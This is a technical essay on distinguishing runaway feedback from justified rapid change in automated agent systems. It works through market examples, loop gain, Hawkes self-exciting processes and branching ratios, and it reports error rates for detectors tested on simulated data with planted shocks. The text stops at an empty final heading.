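# Distinguishing runaway feedback from justified rapid change in automated agent systems

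## Why the size and speed of a change do not show its cause

An automated agent is a program that observes its surroundings, acts on them and then observes the result. Examples include trading algorithms, programs that add or remove servers behind a website, and assistants built on large language models. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes the work of a language-model agent as a loop of planning, acting and observing, and notes that older rule-based automation has such loops too. When many agents act on the same thing, such as a price or a queue of requests, each agent's actions become part of what the others observe.

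Danielsson and Shin (2002), in *Endogenous Risk*, argue that feedback can arise when individuals react to their environment and their actions also affect it. Their example is London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge that began to wobble violently within moments of opening in June 2000. A slight sway made the pedestrians adjust their stance, and because they all adjusted at once, they pushed the bridge further and had to adjust again. The wobble continued after the gust of wind that started it had passed. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, expect something similar among language models, because one model's output becomes the next model's input and small deviations can grow along the way. Their argument is conceptual, and they have not yet tested it.

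A sharp change in an automated agent system is not always a fault. If a company loses its largest customer, its share price should fall quickly. An automatic safeguard against feedback therefore needs a written test, or specification, that flags changes the agents produced among themselves and ignores changes that outside events justify. The obvious tests measure how far and how fast the system moved, but neither measurement shows the cause.

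### A market as the running example

Much of the evidence comes from financial markets, where exchanges record trading in fine detail. An exchange keeps an order book, a list of standing offers to buy or sell at stated prices. The spread is the difference between the highest buying price and the lowest selling price. Market makers, or liquidity providers, post offers both to buy and to sell, and earn the spread when others accept them.

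Trades move prices, which traders call price impact. *The endogenous dynamics of markets* (Bouchaud, 2010) reviews measurements in which a single trade shifts the price in its own direction by about 0.3 of the spread on average. For a large American company, the standing offers at any moment total only about one percent of a day's trading, or one hundred-thousandth of the company's market value. A burst of selling can therefore exhaust the offers to buy near the current price and push the price down, whatever the sellers' reasons.

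Fundamental value is what an asset is worth based on the facts. The experimenter sets it in a designed experiment, but people can only estimate it in a real market.

### One fall, three causes

Suppose a share trades at 100, its fundamental value. In the news-only case, a court ruling against the company lowers the value to 90, and agents that read the ruling sell until the price reaches 90. In the reactions-only case, nothing happens to the company. A fund sells a few shares to raise cash, the price slips, other agents treat the slip as a signal to sell, and the price ends at 90. In the mixed case, a milder ruling lowers the value to 96. The price falls to 96, agents sell in response to that fall, and the price again ends at 90.

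| Case | Fall that the news justifies | Fall beyond that | Final price | Fundamental value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News only | 10 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Reactions only | 0 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Mixed | 4 | 6 | 90 | 96 |

An exchange that halts trading whenever a price drops by 10 within a minute will halt it in all three cases. If the exchange raises the limit to 11, it will halt trading in none of them. Speed does not show the cause either, because a program that reads news can act as quickly as one that reads prices. If each round of reaction takes ten milliseconds, ten rounds take a tenth of a second. Either limit would also halt trading during a justified fall of 20 but not during a baseless cascade of 5.

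Real price changes also combine a response to news with feedback. Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2010), in *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*, divide a crisis fall into a first part caused by bad news and a second caused by feedback from forced sales. In formal models, they write, the feedback can be many times larger than the news that set it off. They also observe that prices sometimes change suddenly and by a large amount when important economic statistics are published, and they consider such jumps arguably a sign that the market is working smoothly.

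### Loop gain

The mixed case follows a simple rule. Let the loop gain, g, be the size of the further change that one unit of change provokes through the agents' reactions. With g = 0.6, the first fall of 4 provokes a fall of 2.4, which provokes one of 1.44, then 0.86, and so on. After four rounds of reaction the price has fallen by 9.2, and it creeps towards 10 without passing it. For a constant g between zero and one, the sum is

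total change = shock × (1 + g + g² + g³ + …) = shock / (1 − g)

The formula can also be derived without the series. The total is the shock plus the change that the total itself provokes, so total = shock + g × total, and solving for the total gives the same result. *Target Atmospheric CO2* (Hansen, Sato and colleagues, 2008) derives the formula for the climate and defines the gain as the feedbacks' share of the whole change. In the mixed case that share is 6 out of 10, and the paper's gain for fast climate feedbacks, such as water vapour, is also 0.6. Doubled carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by about 1.2°C on its own, and these feedbacks bring the warming to 3°C, which is 2.5 times as much.

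The total change rises steeply as the gain, g, nears one. A shock of 1 grows to 2.5 at a gain of 0.6, to 5 at 0.8, to 10 at 0.9 and to 20 at 0.95. These are all cases of amplification, in which the reactions enlarge the change but each round is smaller than the one before, so the process dies out on its own.

At a gain of one, the rounds stop shrinking. A fall of 0.5 provokes another fall of 0.5, then another, and after nineteen rounds the price is down by 10 although nothing new has come in from outside. The reactions-only case can start this way, from a sale too small for anyone to notice. With a gain above one, each round is larger than the last. In both cases the series has no finite sum, so the formula no longer applies. With g = 1.2, for example, it would wrongly turn a fall of 4 into a rise of 20.

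Runaway feedback is amplification with a loop gain of one or more for a time. Something always ends it, such as sellers running out of shares or buyers arriving. Hansen and colleagues make the same point about the climate, where some feedbacks have a finite supply. Melting ice, for example, stops adding to the warming once the ice is gone. A runaway episode can therefore cause a much smaller fall in price than ordinary amplification with a gain just below one.

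The gain of a feedback loop can also change with conditions, so a measurement taken on a quiet day may be a poor guide to the gain on a bad one. After the Millennium Bridge closed, its engineers found that extra pedestrians made little difference to its movement up to 156 people, but ten more made the movement grow sharply. Bouchaud describes a market loop that can strengthen during an event. When prices become more volatile, market makers widen the spread to protect themselves; at a wider spread each trade moves the price further, which raises volatility again. In a model by Danielsson and colleagues, financial institutions with ample capital absorb shocks and hold price swings below the level that news alone would cause. Once losses have reduced that capital, risk limits force the same institutions to sell, which amplifies the next shock.

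Reactions can also work against a change, which makes the gain negative. Bouchaud reports evidence that buying attracts new offers to sell, which keeps trends from building up. Such damping can also leave a price wrong for a while, even though it usually counts as stability. For example, at a gain of −0.5, a price that should fall by 10 falls by only 6.7.

### Where a change began and whether it was warranted

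A change that arises inside the system can be warranted, and one that comes from outside can be unwarranted. In the three cases, however, everything justified came from outside the system and everything unjustified came from within it, and much of the literature treats this pairing as a rule. On the efficient-market view, as *Exogenous and Endogenous Price Jumps Belong to Different Dynamical Classes* (2021) summarises it, only unpredictable outside shocks can cause significant price movements. Danielsson and colleagues reject that view, but they define the feedback component as whatever trading adds beyond the news, which makes it unwarranted by definition.

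Agents that learn from one another can reach a correct price through feedback. Suppose the value of the share drops from 100 to 90 and only one trader knows it. Her sales push the price down by 4. Other agents see the selling, infer that somebody has bad news, and sell too until the price settles at 90. The arithmetic, including the loop gain of 0.6, is the same as in the mixed case, and the final price is correct. An observer who measured only the gain could not distinguish the two cases. Bouchaud points out that private information can reach prices only through price impact, but that if traders merely believe some trades carry information, prices will follow trades even when no trade carries any.

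Agents can also make the same mistake without any feedback between them. If a hundred programs read the same false headline, each can decide to buy without observing the others. The cause is outside the system, and no response is warranted.

On 7 April 2025, after American shares had been falling for days following President Trump's announcement of sweeping tariffs, a headline claimed that he was considering a 90-day pause. NBC News noted that many investors trade through software that scans headlines for signals to buy or sell. Michigan Public (2025) put the swing in share values at $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18 a.m., and Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025) described a swing of 8 percent in about half an hour. The White House denied the report, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, ended the day down 0.2 percent.

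Two days later Trump did pause the tariffs on most countries. The index jumped at once, according to paNOW's *S&P 500 soars 7% after Trump announces 90-day pause on tariffs* (2025), and closed 9.5 percent higher, according to ABC News' *S&P 500 soars 9.5% to one of its biggest gains since WWII* (2025). A threshold of 7 percent would have flagged both days. The news was true this time, but that does not prove that 9.5 percent was the right amount. *Understanding Sectoral Responses to Tariff Uncertainty via a High-Dimensional Mediation Analysis* (2026) interprets the jump as relief that the most extreme outcome had become less likely. It calls the rebound sharp but temporary, since a 10 percent baseline tariff remained and the duties on China went up.

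The false headline involved feedback as well as shared error. *Trump official didn't confirm a tariff pause, but markets rallied* (Czopek, 2025) gives a timeline in which prices began to climb at 10:09, two minutes before the first post on the social network X. The people behind one account with 850,000 followers judged the headline credible "given the market movement" and passed it on. According to NBC News, CNBC first mentioned the claim while trying to explain the rally. The price rise had become evidence for the report that was driving it. Some traders may already have had the headline by 10:09, so the early climb does not show that feedback came first, and the timeline does not show how much of the swing each cause produced.

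Judging whether a price change was justified requires a stated standard for the right price, and in real markets that standard is loose. Bouchaud leans towards the economist Fischer Black's suggestion that even in an efficient market, prices are right only to within a factor of two. If so, a share worth 100 could trade anywhere from 50 to 200, and nobody could show from the price alone that any of the three falls to 90 was a mistake. Judgements are firmest when an experimenter fixed the value in advance. They are next firmest for events like the tariff headline, where others could at least check whether the news was true.

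### What each mistake costs

A test can miss a cascade, and the crash of October 1987 suggests how much damage may follow. Funds worth around $100 billion, about 3 percent of the stock market, followed portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling shares as their price falls. Danielsson and Shin, citing the official Brady Commission report, write that the market fell about 10 percent between Wednesday 14 October and Friday 16 October. The funds' models implied about $12 billion of sales over those days, but the funds had made only about $4 billion, so they still had much to sell when trading opened on Monday 19 October. The commission attributed the size and speed of the crash that followed to portfolio insurance and related strategies.

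The opposite mistake is to halt a justified change because of a false alarm. If an exchange stops the news-only fall at 96, the quoted price stays 6 too high. Holders who need to sell cannot, and anyone who uses the quoted price to value a portfolio or a loan gets the wrong value. Either mistake is possible in the mixed case, since halting at the first movement blocks the fall of 4 that the ruling justified, while never halting allows a further fall of 6 that it did not justify.

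Danielsson and Shin hold that risk generated inside the system does the greatest damage, which is a reason to tolerate some false alarms. But their evidence is three crises, which cannot show how many large movements were harmless. Danielsson and colleagues write that large news-driven movements occur often, so a sensitive test would stop many of them. How to score a specification on a set of cases depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does in the system at hand.

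Evidence on distinguishing runaway feedback from justified rapid change begins with models of events that trigger further events, and with attempts to estimate the models' branching ratio, a counterpart of loop gain, from market data. In simulations and laboratory markets, researchers can introduce a shock, fix an asset's underlying value, or rerun events with an agent removed. Reconstructions of the 2010 Flash Crash, safeguards used on exchanges and computer networks, and experiments with populations of language-model agents give some idea of how well those methods apply to systems where nobody chose the causes.

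## Models in which events trigger further events

An exchange's log is mostly a list of times at which somebody traded, cancelled an offer or moved the price. Like the records of other real systems, it doesn't separate an initial shock from the rounds of reaction that followed, so nobody can read the loop gain directly from it. Fitting a Hawkes process, a statistical model for such lists, gives an estimate of how many events came from outside and how many were triggered by earlier events.

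The statistician Alan Hawkes introduced the model in *Spectra of some self-exciting and mutually exciting point processes* (1971) and suggested epidemics, computer failures and the firing of neurons as possible uses. Seismologists adopted it to model aftershocks. Laub, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Hawkes Models And Their Applications*, suggest that finance may explain the model's surge in popularity over the past 20 years.

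### How past events raise the event rate

In a Poisson process, the simplest model of random events, events arrive at a constant average rate and past events make no difference to future ones. In a Hawkes process, each event raises the rate for a while. If the effect fades exponentially, the rate at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ nβ e^(−β(t − tᵢ)), summed over all events with tᵢ < t

- λ(t) is the intensity, the expected number of events per unit of time at t, given everything that happened before t.
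- μ is the background rate, the rate of events that no earlier event triggered.
- tᵢ is the time of the i-th event.
- n is the branching ratio, the mean number of further events that one event triggers directly.
- β is the speed at which an event's effect fades, and 1/β is the memory time.

Each event immediately raises the rate by nβ, and this increase shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) over each memory time, 1/β. Summed over all later times, the increase comes to nβ × 1/β = n events.

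With a background rate of 2 events per minute, a branching ratio of 0.8 and a memory time of one minute, each event initially adds 0.8 per minute to the rate. That increase falls to 0.29 per minute after one minute and 0.04 after three. Other systems need different decay curves. For example, seismologists use a power law, which fades much more slowly, because aftershocks of a large earthquake can continue for ten years or more.

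### Families of events

The tutorial *Hawkes Processes* (2015) compares the model to a country's population. People immigrate at a steady rate, each person has a random number of children, and the children have children of their own. Background events correspond to immigrants and triggered events to births. *A cluster process representation of a self-exciting process* (Hawkes and Oakes, 1974) proved that every self-exciting process with a finite rate has this structure if it is stationary, meaning that its statistical behavior doesn't change over time.

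A background event has n children on average, n² grandchildren, n³ great-grandchildren and so on. If n is below one, the mean size of the family, including the background event itself, is

1 + n + n² + n³ + … = 1 / (1 − n)

Since μ families start per unit of time, the mean event rate is μ / (1 − n). In the example, each family has five members on average and two families start per minute. That makes 10 events per minute, of which 2 are background events and 8 are triggered.

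This is the same series that gave the total fall in price for a given loop gain. But the branching ratio counts events, while the loop gain measures the size of a change, so ten tiny price moves and ten large ones can give the same n.

Family size varies widely. The number of children per event follows a Poisson distribution, so at n = 0.8 about 45 percent of events have none. The standard deviation of family size is 10, twice the mean. Roughly 3 percent of families reach 30 events or more, or about three an hour if two families start each minute. A burst of 30 reactions to a single outside event is therefore unremarkable in a system well short of runaway feedback.

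### When the triggered share equals n

In the example, 8 out of 10 events are triggered, a share equal to n. Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, derive this result from the family sizes, because a family of 1 / (1 − n) events includes n / (1 − n) descendants. They interpret the branching ratio as the proportion of price changes that the market itself generates.

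The equality holds only for a stationary process. The background share is μ divided by the mean event rate, which equals 1 − n only once the rate has settled at μ / (1 − n). Suppose the system in the example starts with no past events. Its mean rate starts at 2 per minute and rises towards 10. On average, about 25 events occur in the first five minutes, and 10 of them are background events, so the triggered share is about 60 percent even though n is 0.8 throughout.

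The difference between the triggered share and the branching ratio n matters most when n exceeds one, because a share cannot exceed one. In *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes*, Sornette (2026) simulated records in which n was 0.65 except during an episode of eight memory times, when it was 1.35. The median triggered share over the whole record was 92 percent. Anyone who mistook that share for n would conclude that n had come close to one without exceeding it. Sornette instead estimates n as the mean number of events that each event directly triggers, which has no upper limit.

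### Growth when n exceeds one

A process explodes if infinitely many events occur in a finite time. With exponential fading and a branching ratio n above one, the process is not stationary, but it does not explode, because the expected number of events up to any time T is at most μT e^(nβT). Many accounts of the model nevertheless rule out a branching ratio above one. *HawkesRank* (Sornette, Luo and Lera, 2026), for example, requires a value below one for the process to be "well-defined and non-explosive". Sornette's later paper corrects this requirement.

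The mean rate m follows from two opposing effects. The part of the rate that past events contributed, m − μ, fades at speed β, while new events arrive at rate m and each adds nβ. Together these give

dm/dt = β(n − 1)m + βμ

When n is below 1, m settles at μ / (1 − n). When n equals 1, m grows linearly, and when n is above 1, m grows exponentially at rate β(n − 1).

Suppose n in the example jumps from 0.8 to 1.2 for five minutes because a fall in price has activated more of the agents' selling rules. The growth rate is 0.2 per minute, and the mean event rate climbs from 10 to 44 per minute. About 122 events occur in those five minutes instead of the usual 50. When n returns to 0.8, the rate starts to fall, but five minutes later it is still 23 per minute, so the high activity produced by a runaway episode can continue after the episode ends.

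Growth can be slow even when the branching ratio, n, is above one. If each event's influence fades exponentially, n = 1.1 gives growth of 10 percent per memory time. For the slowly fading power law common in earthquake models, Sornette calculates a growth rate of about three millionths per unit of the law's time constant at the same n. But *Loglinear Hawkes processes* (2025) proves that infinitely many events can occur in a finite time in a model where past events multiply the event rate instead of adding to it.

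### The identification problem

A rise in the background rate can produce the same total intensity as a rise in n. The total intensity in the five-minute episode would be exactly the same if n stayed at 0.8 throughout and the background rate rose instead, as it might during a run of news. The table gives the background rate under each explanation.

| Minute | Mean events per minute | Background rate if n rises to 1.2 for five minutes | Background rate if n stays at 0.8 |
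|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 14.4 | 2 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 26.4 | 2 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 44.4 | 2 | 16.1 |
| 7 | 33.0 | 2 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 22.6 | 2 | 2.1 |

In this example, runaway feedback and a surge of outside events produce the same mean event rate at every moment, so no threshold on activity can distinguish them. Of the 122 events expected in the first five minutes, 10 are background events if n rose and about 45 if it did not. A background rate that followed the whole curve, with n at zero, would fit the averages equally well. *Time-frequency analysis of locally stationary Hawkes processes* (2017) credits Chen and Hall with pointing out an identification problem that arises when the background and the triggering can both take any form.

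The remaining evidence is the timing of events relative to earlier ones. Background events occur independently of earlier events, while triggered events follow their parents after delays that depend on the memory time. If feedback produced the surge, more events will occur shortly after earlier ones than the rising rate alone would produce.

This works only if the background rate changes slowly compared with the memory time. A background rate that happened to jump just after each event and fade over the next minute would look exactly like triggering. *Hawkes process with a diffusion-driven baseline* (2025) turns this requirement into a formal condition. In its model, the triggered part of the rate jumps at each event and is smooth in between, while the background varies randomly but without jumps, so the two can be told apart. However, if the assumed background is too smooth to follow real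 changes, the fit attributes those changes to self-excitation and overestimates n, according to *Hawkes process model with a time-dependent background rate* (2017).

Another limit, which Hawkes identified in 1971, is that a self-exciting process can have the same mean rate and the same correlations over time as a process whose rate fluctuates for purely outside reasons. No method that uses only those statistics can tell them apart. He also cites a clustering process, found by M. S. Bartlett, that was identical in every statistical respect to an externally driven one. If the outside driver leaves its own record, the correlations between its events and the system's reveal the driving. Operators therefore have good reason to log the news feed or customer requests alongside the agents' actions.

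*Posterior concentration in spatio-temporal Hawkes processes* (2026) proves that both the background and the triggering can also be identified from independent runs of the same process, even if the background varies over time, provided that n is below one. The background rises and falls at the same times in every run, while the triggered clusters appear in different places. A simulation can supply such runs, but real trading provides only one run of each day.

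### The probability that one event triggered another

The intensity is a sum of separate contributions, one from the background and one from each past event. When a new event j occurs, the probability that it came from a given contribution is that contribution's share of the total:

probability that j is a background event = μ / λ(tⱼ)

probability that event i triggered j = nβ e^(−β(tⱼ − tᵢ)) / λ(tⱼ)

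Suppose an event occurs in the example when the only earlier events were 15 seconds, one minute and three minutes before it. They contribute 0.62, 0.29 and 0.04 to the rate, and the background contributes 2, for a total of 2.96. The new event has a 68 percent chance of being a background event. The chances that it was triggered by each of the three earlier events are 21, 10 and 1 percent, in the same order. At the peak of the runaway episode, where the rate is about 44, an event has less than a 5 percent chance of being a background event.

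These formulas require values for μ, n and β, which the analyst must estimate. A standard method, expectation–maximisation, starts with a guess and computes the probabilities for every event. It then sets μ to the expected number of background events divided by the length of the record, and n to the expected number of children per parent. In that average, parents near the end of the record each count as less than one, because some of their children fall after it ends. The method then recomputes the probabilities with the new values and repeats both steps until the values stop changing.

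Sornette compared such attributions with known cases from the 2015 outbreak of MERS, a respiratory disease, in South Korea. One infected traveller started the outbreak, and an independent study had estimated the typical delay between one patient's symptoms and the next. The method estimated that the traveller infected 27.5 people, against 26 in the contact-tracing records. Patients who fell ill between 17 and 27 May infected 3.9 others on average, and those who fell ill from 28 May infected 0.05, although new cases kept rising until 1 June.

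The attributions were less reliable after the branching ratio had collapsed. The method gave the correct group of parents 87 percent of the probability for documented infections by the traveller, and 94 percent for those by patients who fell ill between 17 and 27 May. For the five documented infections by later patients, it gave the correct group only 17 percent, because it attributed ambiguous cases to the group that had already infected many people. A market analyst could make the same mistake by attributing later, ordinary trades to a runaway episode.

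Sornette found that data from a burst determine the growth rate, β(n − 1), much better than β or n separately. An analyst who does not know the memory time therefore also has trouble determining n, since a memory time of one minute with n = 1.2 gives the same growth rate as a memory time of two minutes with n = 1.4. Both values of n exceed one, so the analyst can still tell that the system crossed the threshold. *A new method for augmenting short time series* (2026) examined a quiet simulated record of six events and found that many combinations of initial effect and fading speed fitted almost equally well as long as their ratio, n, stayed the same.

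### Several agents at once

With several agents, an event by one can raise the rates of the others. Let Gᵢⱼ be the mean number of events by agent i that one event by agent j triggers directly. Agent i's rate is then

λᵢ(t) = μᵢ + Σⱼ Σₖ Gᵢⱼ β e^(−β(t − tⱼₖ))

where tⱼₖ is the time of agent j's k-th event and the sum covers all events before t. The single branching ratio becomes a matrix G, and Hawkes derived the stationary mean rates as (I − G)⁻¹μ, where I is the identity matrix and μ the list of background rates. This is the matrix version of μ / (1 − n).

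The threshold now depends on the spectral radius of G, the size of its largest eigenvalue. The spectral radius is the average factor by which the number of events grows or shrinks from one generation to the next in the long run. If it is below one, the process is stationary.

Suppose each event by agent A triggers an average of 0.5 events by agent B, each event by B triggers an average of 1.8 by A, and neither agent triggers itself. The number of triggered events changes by a factor of 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9 every two generations, so the spectral radius is √0.9, or about 0.95. If each agent also has one background event per minute, A averages 28 events per minute and B averages 15. An engineer who tested either agent alone would measure a branching ratio of zero. If A's effect on B rose from 0.5 to 0.6, the spectral radius would exceed one and activity would grow.

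Above the threshold, an agent's activity is a poor guide to its part in starting the episode. *Long-time asymptotics for multivariate Hawkes processes with long-range interactions* (2026) studies an infinite row of interacting components and proves that they all eventually grow at the same rate. How active each component eventually becomes depends on the average background rate along the row, not on its own background rate.

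A matrix for 100 agents has 10,000 entries, which is a lot to estimate from one log. But according to *Detecting Mutual Excitations in Non-Stationary Hawkes Processes* (2026), the observation time sufficient to learn which agents excite which grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of agents, even when background rates vary. An unrecorded common cause can still mislead the analyst. If two programs read the same headline and one always acts half a second sooner, a fitted matrix may show the faster program triggering the slower one.

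### What the model cannot express

In the standard Hawkes model, an event can only raise the rate of later events. Hawkes assumed this because a rate must not become negative. The assumption excludes the damping that Bouchaud describes in markets, where buying attracts new offers to sell. Nonlinear versions allow events to lower the rate and cut it off at zero, but excitation is then hard to separate from inhibition. In *Modeling Animal Communication Using Multivariate Hawkes Processes*, Kang, Schliep and colleagues (2026) simulated data from an existing model with strong excitation and strong inhibition. When they fitted the same model to those data, it systematically underestimated the excitation.

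The model also leaves out the content of events. Filimonov and Sornette weighted every price change equally, regardless of size or direction, so in their version a run of alternating rises and falls counts as much as a crash. Analysts can attach a number such as trading volume to each event, but the meaning of a message is harder to include.

Two simulations with language-model agents use the Hawkes process only for timing. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (2026) found that agents replied too readily in simulated email networks, and proposed using a Hawkes process to decide when each agent acts while the language model reasons about messages. In *Toward Temporal Realism in City-Scale Crisis Response Simulation using LLM Agents* (2026), the process proposes a time, and the language model accepts or rejects the action and chooses the task. In both designs, each agent's own past actions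 drive its timing, so the branching ratio does not measure how one agent's message persuades another.

Finally, the model contains no fundamental value or other standard of correctness, so it cannot be used to judge whether a response was warranted. A false headline can produce background events. A fund that sells a large holding in fifty pieces, on a schedule fixed in advance, can produce 49 apparently triggered events even though no agent reacted to another. Filimonov and Sornette count such order splitting as endogenous. As with the loop gain, a cascade that moves a price to its correct value can have the same branching ratio as one that began with a mistaken rumour.

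## Detectors tested on simulated data with planted shocks

A Hawkes model becomes a detector once it has a rule for raising an alarm, such as when the estimated branching ratio is significantly above one. Real records cannot show how often the rule is right, because nobody knows for certain what caused the events in them. Koyama and Shinomoto (2020) acknowledge in *The statistical physics of discovering exogenous and endogenous factors* that nobody can rigorously prove their method valid without information about where the events came from, and that a critic might regard its split into outside and inside causes as a subjective interpretation.

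Researchers have tried several substitutes for that information. Koyama and Shinomoto applied their method to Reddit comments about the coronavirus, treating the first comments on each post as responses to the outside world and the follow-up comments as feedback. The method's estimate of the rate of outside-driven comments agreed well with the rate of first comments. But people may also comment on a new post because they have just read the rest of the forum, so some first comments may be feedback too, which weakens this evidence.

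*Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation* (2026) defines a flash crash as a fall of more than 3 percent within five minutes, followed by a meaningful recovery. It labels each crash by whether a relevant news event occurred within a day of it, but an unrelated story can easily fall in that window. Expert judgement is not fully reliable either. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), experts independently traced failures in systems of language-model agents. Their agreement was 0.72 on which component was responsible and 0.64 on the step where the failure began, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

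In a simulation, the tester can plant the cause, hide it from the detector and compare the two afterwards.

### When outside changes are as fast as the feedback

Fujita, Medvedev and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying exogenous and endogenous activity in social media*, tested their detector on simulated data with four planted causes: a slow wave in the rate of outside events, weak self-excitation, stronger self-excitation, and a wave combined with self-excitation. The detector estimates a slowly changing background rate and the strength of self-excitation together, and it identified the causes correctly in all four cases. With the stronger self-excitation, a standard method for estimating event rates showed a fluctuating rate, but the detector correctly attributed the fluctuations to feedback alone. They illustrate each case with an example and give no error rates.

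Koyama and Shinomoto calculated when a similar detector must fail, even if its model is correct. It can report outside variation, feedback, both or neither. If the background rate changes slowly compared with the memory time, the detector misses the outside variation when

σ²τ / μ < 1 / (2(1 − n))

where μ is the mean background rate, σ is its standard deviation and τ is the time over which its fluctuations typically persist. The limit is 0.5 without feedback and 2.5 at n = 0.8, so strong feedback can hide outside changes that would otherwise be visible. The opposite error occurs in a detector that has no term for feedback. If n is above about 0.29, such a detector may report a changing outside rate even when that rate is constant.

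The detector also fails when the outside rate changes as quickly as the feedback acts. It then reports only feedback, even though both causes are present. A run of headlines that arrives as quickly as automated agents react could therefore look like a cascade.

### A runaway episode compared with a surge of outside events

Sornette measured error rates on simulated records, each 40 memory times long, with a background rate of 1.5 events per memory time and a branching ratio n of 0.65. In 200 records, n rose to 1.35 for eight memory times. In another 200, n stayed at 0.65 and the background rate rose five-fold, to 7.5, over the same period. Another 200 had neither change.

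The detector is not given the episode's timing, so it tries many start and end times, fits a separate n before, during and after each candidate episode, and keeps the best fit. It raises an alarm if the improvement in fit over a constant n outweighs a penalty for the extra parameters and the estimated n during the episode exceeds one by more than 1.645 standard errors. A second version also fits a temporary rise in the background rate, alone or together with a change in n, and chooses among all the explanations using the same penalty.

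Sornette compared both versions with a smoothing method that lets the background and n vary freely but averages each over a chosen time span. This method uses a simpler rule, raising an alarm whenever the smoothed n exceeds one.

| Detector | Runaway episodes detected | False alarms with no episode | False alarms during the surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous explanation only | 78% | 0% | 2.5% |
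| Endogenous and exogenous explanations | 71% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Smoothing, background over 10 memory times and n over 2 | 94% | 17% | 34% |
| Smoothing, both over 6 memory times | 61% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Smoothing, both over 2 memory times | 49% | 13% | 9.5% |

Adding the exogenous explanation reduced the number of records with false alarms from five to one, a difference too small to measure precisely. The loss of detections was clearer, with the detector now attributing 12.5 percent of the runaway episodes to outside causes. Under smoothing, the results depended heavily on the chosen time spans. With both set to two memory times, the estimated background could follow the burst, and its median during the episode was six times the true rate. With a much slower background, the fit could account for real surges only by raising n.

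The planted surge was easier to distinguish from a runaway episode than it could have been. Records with a runaway episode had a median of about 750 events. A typical record with the surge had about 310, with a standard deviation of about 50 according to the formulas for family size. A threshold of 450 events would therefore have caught more than half of the runaway episodes with very few false alarms. That threshold would fail against a larger surge, so a harder test should match the two kinds of record on total activity, as in the earlier five-minute example.

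Sornette also did not plant a surge and a runaway episode in the same record, so the error rates do not cover cases in which real news sets off runaway feedback.

### The effect of a wrong memory time

Both versions of the detector used the true memory time in those tests. Sornette then varied the memory time for the version with only the endogenous explanation, using a slightly different statistical test.

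| Memory time used by the detector | Runaway episodes detected | False alarms during the surge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 79% | 4% |
| Twice the true value | 83% | 34% |
| Half the true value | 46% | 0% |
| Estimated from the record | 65% | 4% |

If the assumed memory time is too long, the detector counts outside events during the surge as feedback because they appear to be late responses to earlier events. If it is too short, real responses look like new outside events. Estimating the memory time from the record removed the extra false alarms but lowered the detection rate.

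Koyama and Shinomoto found that setting the memory time too long had nearly the opposite effect, making their detector attribute feedback to outside changes. This is probably because their background rate could vary, whereas Sornette's was constant in these runs and could not account for the surge. Sornette did not repeat the test with the version that also allows for an exogenous explanation, so that version's 0.5 percent false-alarm rate applies only when the memory time is known.

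### How many events a detector needs

Detection depends on how far n exceeds one and on how many events occur during the episode. Sornette combines the two as

ξ = (n − 1) √(E / n)

where E is the number of events in the episode, each weighted by the share of its expected children that fall within the record. If the detector knows when the episode began and ended, the probability of detection is approximately

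Φ(0.73ξ − 1.645)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The factor 0.73 reflects the information lost because the detector has to infer which event triggered which. If it could see the family tree, the factor would be 1.

The formula gives an even chance of detection when E is about 6,000 at n = 1.03, 2,000 at n = 1.05, 150 at n = 1.2 and below 60 at n = 1.35. The five-minute example, with n = 1.2 and about 122 events, would be detected roughly 43 percent of the time. A busy exchange can produce thousands of events within seconds, but a group of twenty agents exchanging a few hundred messages could have a weak runaway episode that no method of this kind would detect.

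The detector raised no alarms during long cascades when the branching ratio n stayed at or below one. Sornette simulated 50 records at each of three constant ratios, 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00, and these records contain large bursts that end on their own. Zero alarms in 150 records puts the false-alarm rate below 2 percent at 95 percent confidence. However, the detector also raises no alarm for strong amplification just below the threshold, and an operator may want one.

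### Why a constant branching ratio can read close to one

Analysts often fit one branching ratio, n, to a whole record. In Sornette's records with a runaway episode, n averaged 0.79 over time, but the median fitted value was 0.96. In 86 percent of these records, the fit was consistent with a value of one or more. The episode lasts only eight of the record's 40 memory times, but it contains a large share of the events and so has a disproportionate influence on the fit.

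The opposite error can also occur. A constant-n fit to the 2015 MERS outbreak gave a branching ratio of 1.77, suggesting that the disease was still spreading out of control at the end of the record, although the ratio had already collapsed by then.

A changing background rate can produce the same estimate near one without any feedback. In *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013), Filimonov and Sornette simulated events with a true branching ratio of zero and a background rate that switched between levels. The fitted ratio was close to one, and a standard goodness-of-fit check did not reveal the error. A constant-n estimate near one is therefore compatible with steady strong feedback, a brief runaway episode or no feedback.

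### Data made with the detector's own model

Sornette's detector assumes a Hawkes process with exponential fading and abrupt changes in n or the background rate, and his simulator generated data from exactly that process. Researchers who reconstruct hidden causes from measurements call this the inverse crime. *The inverse crime* (Wirgin, 2018) defines it as using the same, or nearly the same, theoretical ingredients to create and analyse the data. *Asteroid models from generalised projections* (2020) warns that such tests can produce far too confident results, and that changing only the numerical resolution does not solve the problem. The noise and the physical assumptions should differ too.

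Fujita and colleagues raise the same concern about their simulations. To check, they gave their detector memory times between 10 and 600 seconds when the true value was 300, and it still found both outside variation and feedback. The memory kept its exponential shape throughout these tests. Sornette did not test other shapes either, and notes that an exponential model fitted to slowly fading feedback may attribute events to the wrong period.

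Same-model tests are still useful for finding failures, since a detector that performs badly on ideal data is unlikely to do better on other data. But their error rates probably understate the errors a detector would make on agents that damp some changes, split large orders or respond to what a message says. Testing a detector on those agents requires a simulator that generates events from the agents' rules rather than from a Hawkes process.

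### A benchmark for agent simulations

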